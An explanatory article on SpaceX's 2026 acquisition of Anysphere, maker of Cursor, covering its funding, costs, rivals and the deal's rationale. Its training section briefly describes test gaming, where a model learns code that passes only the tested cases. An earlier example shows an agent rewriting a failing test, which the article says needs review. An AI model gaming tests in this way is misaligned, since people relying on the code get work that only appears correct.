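# SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor

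## What did SpaceX buy, and who were the two companies?

In 2026 SpaceX bought Anysphere, the San Francisco company that made the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, is a rocket, satellite and artificial intelligence company. They signed the merger agreement on June 16, days after SpaceX's shares began trading on the stock market, and completed the purchase on August 14. Anysphere became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, as SpaceX had planned in a filing with the US securities regulator, according to ANI's *SpaceX to acquire AI coding startup Cursor in $60 billion deal* (2026). On November 30 SpaceX renamed Cursor as Grok Build, after Grok, its family of AI models.

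Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Anysphere in 2022, four years before the sale. The company is also called Cursor in SpaceX's filings and many news reports, so the name can mean either the company or its product.

### What Cursor does

Programmers write software as text in a formal language and save it in files. Together these files form a codebase, which may contain thousands of files that depend on one another. Programmers work on them in a code editor, which is roughly a word processor for code. It colours the different parts of an instruction, marks errors, and can search every file at once. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code is one of the most widely used editors. Microsoft publishes its core for anyone to reuse, and Anysphere built Cursor on that core, so programmers who switched from Visual Studio Code found most things in the same place.

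Cursor came out in 2023, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026). In the early versions, the AI mostly finished what the programmer had begun to type. When it announced the completed sale, the Cursor team described the change since then as a move from "completing the next few lines of code" to building "AI teammates". The more usual term is coding agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a programming task in several steps by searching, editing and running code.

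Suppose a programmer at a small online shop asks Cursor to make shipping free for orders over $50. In a typical case, the agent searches the shop's code for "shipping" and finds three places: the file that calculates the cost at checkout, the page that displays the basket, and a test, which is code that checks other code. The agent adds a rule to the checkout file that sets the shipping cost to zero when an order exceeds $50, and changes the basket page to show the word "free". It then runs the shop's tests, and one fails because it still checks for a $5 shipping charge on a $60 order. The agent reads the error message, updates the test to match the new rule, and reruns the tests, which all pass. The programmer then sees the old and new lines side by side in the editor and accepts or rejects the changes.

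Larger jobs follow the same process but take longer. Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7* describes one of the product's later models as using tools, checking its own work and adjusting its approach over many steps.

That checking has limits, even for the shipping rule. "Over $50" could mean before or after a discount, and if nobody wrote a test for discounted orders, the tests pass either way. The agent also rewrote the one failing test itself. It was right to, but a programmer would want to review the change.

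The National (2026) named Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung and Stripe among the companies that routinely used Cursor by the time of the sale. It quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that AI now assisted all of the company's engineers, "some 40,000", and that productivity had "gone up incredibly". This is decent evidence that big companies had adopted Cursor, but it doesn't reliably show how much faster anyone worked with it, because the quotation comes from Cursor's own website and Nvidia had invested in Anysphere in 2025.

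### Editor, harness and model

The shipping example used three separate pieces of software, and SpaceX did not buy everything Cursor's users relied on.

The language model takes in text and returns text, and is trained on enormous amounts of writing and code. It cannot open a file on its own. When the agent "searched" the shop's code, the model only wrote a request for a search, and the agent harness carried it out. A harness is the software that turns a language model into an agent by giving it tools, context and instructions. It sends the model the programmer's request, the relevant code and a list of available tools. It then runs whichever tool the model requests, sends back the result, and repeats the process until the job is done. The editor is the window where the programmer types the request and reads the changed lines.

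The harness and the model exchange little more than text, so one model can replace another, though some will work better than others. Anysphere made this a selling point of Cursor. Users could choose Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, the GPT models from OpenAI, Grok, or Anysphere's own model, Composer.

The harness can also run without the editor, and SpaceX used it that way after the purchase. SpaceX's AI division had already launched a coding tool named Grok Build in May 2026. It ran in a terminal, a window where the user types commands and reads text, and went first to subscribers on the SuperGrok Heavy plan (ProPakistani, 2026). When SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" in November, it began running the terminal tool on Cursor's harness but kept the tool's existing interface, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The desktop editor also kept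 the harness. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credited it with making Cursor popular.

SpaceX bought an editor, a harness, the team that had built them, a modest line of in-house models and a large base of paying users. The purchase did not include Claude, Gemini or GPT, which belong to companies that compete with SpaceX's own AI division. Cursor's users could keep choosing those models only as long as these companies were willing to supply them.

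### How a rocket company came to own an AI laboratory

SpaceX became known for launching rockets and then for selling internet access through its Starlink satellites. Its AI business came from xAI, a separate company that Musk and 11 researchers founded in 2023, according to Wikiwand's *SpaceXAI*. xAI's main product was Grok, which began as a chatbot. In 2025 xAI bought the parent company of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and on February 2, 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, including X, according to the chronology in *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026).

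SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) with xAI is dated January 31 and set the closing for February 2. Each ordinary xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, but people who worked for xAI could instead take $75.46 in cash for each unrestricted share they held. If the two options were worth the same, a SpaceX share was worth about $527 at the time, or about $105 adjusted for the five-for-one split that May.

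Philyaw and Curriden (2026) reported in *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger* that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which would make it the largest merger ever. They added that the numbers were "largely dependent on Musk himself". That seems a fair warning, since neither company had a stock market price in February, Musk led both, and the merger agreement mentions a "sole director" on xAI's side. Two Musk companies settled the $250 billion figure between themselves, and no outside bidder had tested it.

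Musk's stated reason for the merger was electricity. AI models need compute, the processing capacity of very large numbers of specialised chips. Musk argued that solar-powered satellites could get enough power for it, while data centres on the ground could not without hardship for the people and environment around them. He calculated that launching a million tons of satellites a year, each ton carrying 100 kilowatts of computing, would add 100 gigawatts annually. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, makes the same case in more sober language, citing the company's reusable rockets and experience of building satellites in bulk. All of this was still a plan at the end of 2026. A Chinese-language report on the renaming, 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), gives 2027 as the target for launching Starmind, the first of the computing satellites.

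SpaceX's AI division runs the Colossus and Colossus II data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Fortune (2026) reported plans for a third in the area, a $20 billion project in Mississippi called MACROHARDRR, probably a pun on Microsoft. The division also includes Grok and X, which had about 550 million monthly users in early 2026, and Cursor has been part of it since August.

Including xAI and X, SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Semafor broke down the adjusted profit figures in the prospectus, which look much better because they leave out some costs. By that measure, the satellite business made $7.1 billion and the AI business lost $1.2 billion. Musk held 85.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders had little power to overrule a decision to spend more on AI.

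The division has had three names in a year, which makes the sources harder to follow. It was xAI when SpaceX bought it. It became SpaceXAI on May 6, 2026, and most reports on the Cursor deal use that name. On October 4, a user on X asked Musk about changing it to SpaceXSI, and Musk agreed. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) explained that "SI" stands for super intelligence, and that President Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that this term should replace "artificial intelligence". Musk gave no date for the change, but SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026), from October 22, uses the new name.

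### Timeline, April to December 2026

- April 19: Anysphere grants SpaceX an exclusive call option, a right without a duty to buy the company. The date comes from the merger agreement, by way of Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*
- April 21: SpaceX makes the arrangement public. It may buy Anysphere for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026).
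- May 6: xAI becomes SpaceXAI.
- Mid-May: The AI division launches the original Grok Build, its terminal coding tool.
- May 20: SpaceX publishes the prospectus for its listing.
- June: SpaceX lists its shares in a record-breaking offering, "just days" before the next step, as w.media's *SpaceX exercises option to acquire Cursor for US$ 60 billion* (2026) put it.
- June 16: SpaceX and Anysphere sign the merger agreement.
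- July 8: The AI division releases Grok 4.5, which it says it trained alongside Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.
- August 12: Grok 4.6 follows. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* presents it as a joint release with SpaceXAI.
- August 14: SpaceX completes the purchase.
- August: OpenAI says that it will cut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12.
- October 4: Musk agrees to rename the AI division SpaceXSI.
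- November 12: OpenAI's original cut-off date passes with the access still in place.
- November 30: SpaceX renames Cursor Grok Build.
- Early December: OpenAI's models remain available in the renamed product, with no end date announced.

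## How did Anysphere grow from a student startup to a $60 billion sale?

Anysphere's founders, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, were classmates at MIT. In 2021 they were still deciding whether to do AI research at a university, join an existing AI company or start their own. They incorporated Anysphere in 2022. *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that before they built a code editor, their first idea was a "copilot for mechanical engineers", which they liked partly because the field looked "sleepy and uncompetitive". Two of the four were also working on encrypted messaging.

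Neither project succeeded. Meanwhile, the founders were obsessed with GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft coding assistant that went on sale to individual programmers in 2022, and they saw ways to improve on it. They had stayed out of AI coding because they thought it was too competitive. After about six months, when by Truell's account they were desperate, they entered the field anyway.

Truell, who became chief executive, had already impressed the investor Ali Partovi. *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (Goel and Rollet, 2026) describes a coding test that Partovi gave him in 2019, when Truell was 18. It was supposed to take about an hour, and Truell finished in less than 10 minutes. Partovi later became one of the company's first investors.

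### An editor of its own

Copilot worked as an add-on inside other companies' editors, so it could do only what those editors allowed. Truell told Garfinkle (*Cursor’s crossroads*, 2026) that the founders wanted "the ability to edit anything on the screen" and to guide the programmer from one change to the next.

Suppose a programmer adds a currency setting to a function that calculates prices, and a dozen other lines in the codebase use that function. A simple completion tool can finish the line the programmer is typing. Cursor could also predict which line needed to change next, take the programmer there and propose the edit, which the programmer accepted by pressing Tab. Cursor's *Series A and Magic* described routine restructuring of code as shrinking to single "tabs". The founders built Cursor on the free core of Visual Studio Code, so they didn't have to write the rest of an editor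 themselves.

Anysphere released Cursor in March 2023. By that November, it had indexed 150,000 codebases so that its AI could search them.

### Five funding rounds in 25 months

Investors valued Anysphere at $400 million in 2024 and $29.3 billion in November 2025. Revenue grew about as fast. The usual measure is annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. When Anysphere's annualised revenue reached $500 million in June 2025, The Information calculated that the company was probably earning a little over $40 million a month from subscriptions.

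| Announced | Raised | Lead investor | Valuation | Annualised revenue around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 (seed) | $8 million | OpenAI Startup Fund | – | about $1 million |
| August 2024 (Series A) | $60 million | Andreessen Horowitz | $400 million | about $19 million |
| January 2025 (Series B) | $105 million | Thrive Capital | about $2.5 billion | $100 million |
| June 2025 (Series C) | $900 million | Thrive Capital | $9.9 billion | $500 million |
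| November 2025 (Series D) | $2.3 billion | Accel and Coatue | $29.3 billion | over $1 billion |
| April 2026 (talks only) | about $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital | over $50 billion | $2.7 billion |

Anysphere's first investors had ties to its competitors. The seed round's backers included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, as McKay noted in *Anysphere Raises $8M to Build Cursor, an AI-Powered IDE*. OpenAI invested again in 2024, and Google and Nvidia joined in November 2025, according to Cursor's press release (2025). OpenAI and Google therefore owned parts of a company that bought their models and competed with their coding tools.

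News of a funding round often got out before the company announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Anysphere reportedly raises $100M for its AI-driven Cursor code editor* (2024) covered the January 2025 round in December 2024. One reason it gave for the sixfold jump in valuation was that annualised revenue had grown more than tenfold between April and October 2024, to $48 million.

Each valuation was roughly 20 to 30 times annualised revenue, so nearly all of the rise in valuation came from higher sales. The multiple was about 21 for the 2024 round, then 25, 20, 29 and, for the talks in April 2026, 19. The $19 million revenue figure for 2024 is an estimate from Sacra's *Cursor at $100M ARR*. The other revenue figures came from the company, investors or unnamed people, and none of the figures comes from audited accounts.

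The last annualised revenue figures before the sale differ. A May 2026 report put the figure at $3 billion, and in June Goel and Rollet cited a Forbes figure of $4 billion, double that of three months earlier. Both could be right, because at that pace revenue would grow from $3 billion to about $3.8 billion in a month.

Anysphere grew exceptionally fast by any of these counts. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that Slack, the workplace messaging company, took two and a half years to reach $100 million in annualised revenue and Dropbox took four. Cursor took less than two years from its launch. But a multiple of revenue doesn't account for the cost of earning that revenue, which was high for Anysphere.

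### From single programmers to company contracts

Cursor first grew through people who paid for it themselves. Sacra estimated that it reached $100 million in revenue with about 360,000 customers, mostly individual developers on plans of $20 to $40 a month, who paid an average of $276 a year. Wiz, a security software company that also grew very fast, reached the same revenue with about 260 customers paying $384,000 each.

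Those individuals then brought Cursor into their workplaces. Barry McCardel, who runs the data analytics company Hex, told Au Yeung (2025) that he bought a company account because so many of his developers had their own. Hex paid roughly $40,000 a year for 70 people, or about $570 each, twice the average Sacra calculated for the earlier customers.

Anysphere then signed larger contracts. Its annualised revenue rose from about $200 million to $500 million in roughly two months in the spring of 2025, and The Information attributed part of that growth to deals with companies such as Uber. In a November 2025 press release, Cursor said revenue from large companies had grown a hundredfold that year, but it gave no starting figure. A Bloomberg source, relayed by Çelebi (2026), estimated that corporate buyers supplied about 60% of revenue by early March 2026, or about $1.2 billion a year at the $2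 billion annualised rate of the time.

Anysphere added agents to Cursor in 2024, and by March 2026, 95% of Cursor users used them, according to the company's president, Oskar Schulz. Cursor also improved when Anthropic, OpenAI or Google released a model that was better at programming, because Anysphere could offer that model in Cursor, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5 on the day of its release in August 2025.

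### Three acquisitions

Anysphere also bought other startups, mostly for their people. In November 2024 it acquired Supermaven, whose founder, Jacob Jackson, had built a code-completion tool. The team joined Anysphere, which released a new version of Cursor's completion model two months later. Anysphere shut down Supermaven's product in late 2025.

In July 2025, Anysphere bought Koala, which made software for managing customer relationships. Anysphere had no use for the software. It wanted several of Koala's engineers for a new team that would prepare Cursor for large companies, which expect features such as central control over who uses a tool and records of how it is used. Koala later closed.

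Anysphere made a bigger commitment in December 2025, when it bought Graphite for cash and shares, reportedly at a price well above Graphite's last valuation of $290 million. Graphite's product helps programmers review one another's changes before adding them to a shared codebase. Reviewing gets harder when agents write much of the code, because they can produce changes faster than people can read them.

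These deals probably did more to support the growth than to start it. Annualised revenue was $48 million before Anysphere bought Supermaven, and had passed $1 billion before it agreed to buy Graphite. The Koala deal most likely helped sales more than the others, since it came just as company contracts were taking over from individual subscriptions.

### Paying competitors for the models

*Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reports that Anysphere's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product, was below zero in the summer of 2025. Companies that sell software by subscription usually have gross margins of 70% to 80%, because most software costs very little to supply to one more customer. Anysphere, however, had to pay Anthropic or OpenAI whenever a user sent a request to Claude or GPT.

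Model makers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, for both what a model reads and what it writes. Agents are expensive to run because they send the model more code, test results or error messages at each step, so a job with 40 steps can use many times as many tokens as a single question. A customer on a flat monthly plan has no reason to care about the difference.

Dotan's sources attributed most of the losses to some individual developers who used their subscriptions very heavily. Contracts with large companies had far better margins because these customers paid per user and also for usage. Anysphere was in no immediate danger. It had about 150 employees and around $1 billion in cash, which it was spending slowly.

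### The pricing dispute of July 2025

Until June 2025, the $20 Pro plan included 500 fast requests a month, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. Subscribers who used them up could still make unlimited slower requests, according to FinTech Weekly's *Cursor's Pro Plan Rework Sparks Confusion, Frustration, and Refunds*. Although the plan counted requests, Anysphere paid for tokens. The company conceded that the hardest requests cost "an order of magnitude more than simple ones", in a passage quoted in Willison's *Cursor* (2025).

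A subscriber on the old plan could use more than the $20 fee covered. Anysphere estimated that $20 would buy about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at API prices, the rates that model makers charge other businesses, or about 9 cents a request. The plan allowed 250 such requests, so a subscriber who used all of them on typical work consumed about $22 worth. If a subscriber gave the agent only long jobs at, say, 50 cents each, the same 250 requests would cost $125. These figures exclude the slower requests, which had no limit.

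On June 16 Anysphere stopped counting requests and switched to a dollar budget. The Pro plan included $20 of model use a month at API prices, and subscribers could buy more at cost. Use remained unlimited in "Auto" mode, where Cursor chooses the model. A new plan called Ultra cost $200 a month and allowed 20 times as much use as Pro.

Many subscribers misunderstood the change. Some thought "unlimited" covered every model, kept working as before and ran up charges. Gülen (2025) reported in *The $20 AI trap Cursor didn’t warn you about* that Truell apologised on July 4 for the unclear communication, which he admitted "came as a surprise to many of you". On its forum, Cursor (2025) offered full refunds for unexpected charges between June 16 and July 4.

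The replies on the forum were mostly angry, but one is good evidence about costs. A subscriber on a $20 plan described a banner in Cursor saying they had saved $200 on model use that month. At API prices, Anysphere had supplied that subscriber with at least ten times what it charged. People who post complaints on a forum aren't typical customers, though, and the company said the vast majority of Pro subscribers never used up the included amount. That fits Dotan's account that a minority of users caused most of the losses.

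The new plan limited those losses but made Cursor harder to sell to individuals. One forum user asked why anyone should buy $20 of model use through Cursor when they could buy it directly from the model's maker. Willison noticed that Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, had a $200 plan on the same terms, with 20 times the use of its $20 plan. He expected that most engineers could justify only one such subscription and would be less likely to try the other after choosing.

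### A supplier becomes the main rival

Anthropic had launched Claude Code in February 2025 as a "research preview". Its executives had privately assured Anysphere's leaders that it was more of a research effort than a big commercial push, according to a person who spoke to Goel and Rollet. A year later Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

The two companies clearly still depended heavily on each other. One Anysphere employee recalled to Goel and Rollet that Cursor had at one point, early on, supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. But Anthropic had the advantage in setting prices. It could run its own models at cost, while Anysphere in effect paid the retail price for them, as Garfinkle put it, and could not reasonably match Claude Code's prices.

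Customers saw the risk too. Kyle Cesmat, an engineering manager at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked in Au Yeung's article what would happen if Google cut off Cursor's access to its models and then built its own version. Anthropic had already cut off Windsurf, another coding startup, while Windsurf was negotiating a sale to OpenAI.

On January 5, 2026, Truell called the whole staff to a meeting that one employee described as an "emergency." He told them that Anysphere had to build its own AI model, that it would cancel unnecessary meetings, and that some of them might have to change teams that week. The company had already released a coding model, Composer, in October 2025, so this meant putting far more effort into existing work.

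Anysphere's losses that winter help explain the urgency. The Information reported that its gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January, which means it spent $123 on direct costs for every $100 of revenue. One of its backers told Garfinkle that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business", and on these figures Anysphere was making only 81 cents.

By April the gross margin had become slightly positive. Sacra attributed this to Composer and to sending more requests to cheaper models. It found that Anysphere now made money on large companies before overheads but still lost money on individual accounts. But gross margin leaves out salaries and the cost of developing new models, so the company as a whole could still have been losing money. The Information also cited Cursor as an example of a startup that books part of its spending on running AI models as marketing, which improves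 the gross margin without reducing the overall loss.

### Departures, and talks at $50 billion

Lunnemark, one of the four founders, had left in October 2025 to start a research lab, Integrous Research, but apparently kept his shares. After the funding round that November, Forbes estimated that each founder, including Lunnemark, owned 4.5% of Anysphere, worth at least $1.3 billion, according to Ngo (2025), in *4 MIT graduates who built the popular AI coding tool Cursor*. At the $60 billion sale price, that share would be worth $2.7 billion. Some coverage of the sale, including Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, still described him as being at the company.

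Anysphere's head of engineering left in early 2026. Two other engineers, Jason Ginsberg and Andrew Milich, went to xAI around the time it became part of SpaceX. In February a startup called Valon stopped using Cursor, and posts saying "Cursor is dead" spread on X.

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and an Anysphere board member, thought this was absurd. *The rise and uncertain future of $29 billion AI coding startup Cursor* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes him as saying he didn't see "anything but total success" in the numbers. He had a point about revenue, because the annualised rate had doubled in three months even as some individual developers were leaving for Claude Code. His remark is harder to reconcile with the gross margin, which was minus 23% in the most recently reported quarter. His firm also had money at stake in Anysphere, and within a month it was preparing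 to invest more.

On April 17 Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026) reported that Andreessen Horowitz would co-lead the new round and that Nvidia planned to take part. The $50 billion valuation excluded the new money, while the $29.3 billion valuation from the previous November included it, so the comparable figure was about $52 billion. Despite Anysphere's thin margins, investors had already offered more than it was seeking, according to TechCrunch's *Sources*, though the terms could still change.

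But Anysphere also needed more chips to train its own models, and SpaceX had them. On April 21, four days after the Bloomberg report, SpaceX announced that it had an option to buy Anysphere. The announcement surprised many employees. Only a month earlier, Truell had told Garfinkle that he wanted to build a "long-lasting, independent, generational company".

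## Why did SpaceX want an AI coding company?

Anysphere needed chips in the spring of 2026 and SpaceX had plenty, but it is less obvious what SpaceX needed from Anysphere. SpaceX gave its reasons in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it published on May 20 and then revised. The passages on Cursor in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) date from June 3, 13 days before the companies signed the merger agreement. Some analysts said more bluntly that Grok had fallen behind and SpaceX was paying to catch up.

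### SpaceX's own case

SpaceX builds about 80% of Starship, its largest rocket, in-house, and it wants to run its AI business the same way. This strategy, called vertical integration, is to own the data centres, the models that run in them and the applications people use. SpaceX already had the Colossus data centres and Grok. It was weaker in applications, especially ones for work, and it described Cursor as a "compelling extension" of the strategy.

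SpaceX said it chose software development because programmers use AI tools often and for work that matters to their employers. It also said that the work produces well-structured data and that programmers find out quickly whether something works. Besides finished code, Cursor captures the prompts that programmers type, the successive versions of a change, and their decisions about how to organise a program. SpaceX expected this data to improve Grok.

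SpaceX also expected more demand for its chips and models. Coding agents use models heavily, so a large base of programmers creates steady demand for inference, which means running a trained model. Cursor could also offer Grok inside the editor programmers already used, so SpaceX wouldn't have to persuade them to open a new product.

The strategy directly affects Anysphere's bills from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the passages on Cursor don't mention them. When a Cursor user sends a job to a SpaceX model in a SpaceX data centre, SpaceX pays for its own chips and electricity instead of a competitor's retail price. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* compared this to vertical integration in rockets, where it said SpaceX had cut the cost of reaching orbit from $10,000 a kilogram to about $100. That overstates the reduction. SpaceX's own filing gives about $2,700 a kilogram for the first Falcon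 9, down from a historical average of $18,500, and treats a 99% cut as a goal for Starship.

SpaceX worded nearly all of this as belief or expectation, as companies do in a prospectus. It said that it had done only "preliminary due diligence" on Anysphere, and that Cursor's revenue might change significantly after a purchase. SpaceX reported that Anysphere had $3.1 billion in assets, including $2.7 billion in cash, and $0.55 billion in liabilities at the end of January 2026. Anysphere's net assets were thus about 4% of the $60 billion price. SpaceX expected to record most of the price as goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify separately.

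### Why code is useful for training

SpaceX's argument about quick feedback depends on how companies train language models. A model first learns by predicting text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A person or another model has to score an essay, which is slow or unreliable, but a computer can do much of the scoring for code. A compiler, which translates code into instructions a machine can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Tests then check whether the code gives the right results.

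Suppose the code for the online shop that wanted free shipping on orders over $50 has to pass three tests: shipping should be free on a $60 order, $5 on a $40 order, and $5 on an order of exactly $50. A model makes eight attempts. Two don't compile. Three make shipping free from $50 upwards, so they fail the $50 test. One makes shipping free on every order and fails two tests. The other two pass all three, and training makes the model more likely to write code like those two. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a company with enough chips can repeat this for a very large number of tasks.

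The weakness is that a model learns to pass the tests, whatever they check. Code that handled orders of exactly $40, $50 and $60 correctly, and no others, would pass them all. Records from real work can help. If a programmer accepts a change and rewrites half of it ten minutes later, the change had a problem the tests missed. Real requests are also vaguer than test problems. A programmer might ask for free shipping "on big orders" and correct the agent when it guesses $100.

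SpaceX's argument about data is therefore plausible. Franco Granda, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, noted that Anysphere had already trained Composer on data from Cursor's users. But the value of the data depends on how much of it customers allow SpaceX to use, and large companies tend to be wary of letting anyone train on their private code. Anthropic and OpenAI also run popular coding agents, so they can learn from the same kind of work. Cursor's data was probably more useful to SpaceX for catching up with them than for getting ahead.

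### The coding market in the first half of 2026

AI coding tools were growing very quickly. Anthropic announced on February 12 that Claude Code's annualised revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year, to $2.5 billion, and that its weekly users had doubled in the same six weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's total annualised revenue grew even faster in the following months, from $14 billion in February to $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, according to another post by Willison (2026). If Claude Code had kept its February share of about 18%, it would have brought in roughly $8.4 billion a year by May, but its actual share may have risen or fallen.

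Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's competing coding agent, Codex, had more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March, more than triple the number when OpenAI released a new model for it in February. By June 2 it had more than 5 million, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth of those users were office workers who mostly wanted reports, spreadsheets and data analysis. SpaceX and Cursor were aiming for the same customers when they announced in April that they would build AI for both coding and "knowledge work".

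Codex's user numbers can't be compared with Claude Code's revenue to show which product was bigger. But OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, told staff in July that the company had been playing catch-up in coding, according to Quartz (2026). Taylor was encouraged by people who had used Claude Code heavily, "ended up with a very high bill" and looked for something else. OpenAI was not a struggling business, though. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter* relayed a report that it took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, nearly $1 billion more than Anthropic, with Codex among the reasons.

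Forecasts hadn't kept up with this growth. In March, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited a projection that the market for coding tools would grow from $7.65 billion in 2025 to $22.2 billion in 2030. If the rough estimate for Claude Code is right, Claude Code and Cursor together had already reached about half the 2030 figure by May 2026.

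SpaceX had very little of the AI coding market. In 2025 its AI division, then a separate company called xAI, released grok-code-fast-1, a model for AI code editors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its first coding agent, the original Grok Build, came out 15 months after Claude Code, and only as an early beta (Ticong, 2026).

About 117 million people a month used Grok's features in early 2026, roughly a fifth of everyone on Grok and X. But SpaceX's AI division had an operating loss of $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter. It also accounted for about three-quarters of SpaceX's capital spending that quarter, mostly because data centres are so expensive. The division's operating loss for 2025 was $6.4 billion, compared with $1.2 billion in the adjusted figures.

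The best customer for those data centres was Anthropic, a competitor, which agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until 2029, as Fortune (2026) reported from the prospectus. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI division's revenue in 2025. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* argued that if Grok were what protected SpaceX from competition, Anthropic would be the last company to rent the servers that train it. SpaceX had already said in the same filing that it had enough capacity for both Grok and the companies renting its servers. That may well be true, but it supports Morningstar's point, because SpaceX had chips to spare and too few paying customers for its own models.

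### Departures from xAI

It was also losing the people who built those models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, nine of Musk's 11 cofounders at xAI had left by mid-March 2026, four of them in the previous few weeks, and about a dozen senior engineers had gone too. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* puts the departures at ten of 12 founders. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* names the two who remained besides Musk, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, which is consistent with nine departures.

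The departures interrupted work on products. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) noted that Guodong Zhang, who left in March, had overseen image generation. Toby Pohlen left only weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, a project to build an agent that could do any office worker's job. xAI reportedly paused the project. In June, SpaceX still listed Macrohard among its plans, as a joint project with Tesla, Musk's car company.

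Musk had told staff in February that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. On March 12 he went further, writing on X that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Sherry (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Admits xAI ‘Wasn’t Built Right’* that he was responding to news that xAI had hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who led product and engineering work at Cursor.

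Both new hires reported directly to Musk. According to The Decoder, he had recently admitted at a conference that Grok trailed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and said that xAI aimed to close the gap by the middle of 2026, which was then about three months away. He brought in people from SpaceX and Tesla to help with the restructuring. He also reviewed rejected job applications with a colleague and publicly apologised to good candidates xAI had turned down.

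On April 19, less than six weeks after Musk's post, Anysphere granted SpaceX the option to buy it. Nothing in the public record shows that Milich and Ginsberg suggested the deal. But Musk had already decided that Cursor's people could help fix Grok's weakness in coding, and had set a deadline that two hires were unlikely to meet.

### Could SpaceX have got the same things for less?

SpaceX later moved its own terminal tool onto Cursor's harness, which suggests that it thought Cursor's was better. It had already built a coding tool, the original Grok Build, and could have paid for many teams as small as Anysphere's was in the summer of 2025, but a good coding agent takes a lot of refinement.

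SpaceX didn't have to buy Anysphere to get the data either. Under a separate agreement in April, Anysphere was to contribute data, know-how and some of its staff's time to improving Grok, in return for computing capacity. By June, however, SpaceX could either turn down the purchase, pay $10 billion in cash fees and keep the benefits of the joint work, or issue $60 billion in shares and own the company. Owning it therefore cost $50 billion more, although paying in shares isn't quite the same as paying in cash.

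Control was part of what SpaceX got for the difference. Without the purchase, the companies would have jointly owned any models they developed together, and each could have sold them without sharing the money. Anysphere could also have used what it learned on SpaceX's chips to compete with Grok, or sold itself to another AI company after its exclusivity obligations ended.

Hiring people one at a time would have been cheaper, at least in theory. Even with 1,000 employees at the time of the sale, Anysphere would have cost $60 million per employee. SpaceX had already shown that it could recruit from Cursor, but not that it could keep AI researchers. A purchase doesn't solve that problem, since employees can leave afterwards. SpaceX said it expected to retain "certain Cursor talent" through pay and incentives, which falls short of a plan to keep everyone. But a purchase does bring over a team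 that already works well together.

Cursor's customers were the hardest thing for SpaceX to get any other way. Forrester's *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?* called them the biggest gain, counting about 50,000 companies whose programmers used Cursor. Forrester argued that SpaceX had sold rockets to a handful of government buyers and could not have got into so many firms with its own sales team. This slightly understates SpaceX's experience with business customers, since airlines, cruise lines and John Deere buy Starlink internet access from it. But they don't buy software from it, and in June SpaceX was still saying it intended to build up a specialised sales force for Grok.

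ABI Research was more enthusiastic. It expected Cursor to give Grok a strong route into large companies, and saw this as a long-term problem for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its reason was that programmers trusted Cursor because it worked with any company's models. But that trust might not survive if SpaceX favoured Grok, which weakens the argument. Granda had warned in April that pushing Cursor towards Grok could drive away the users who made it valuable.

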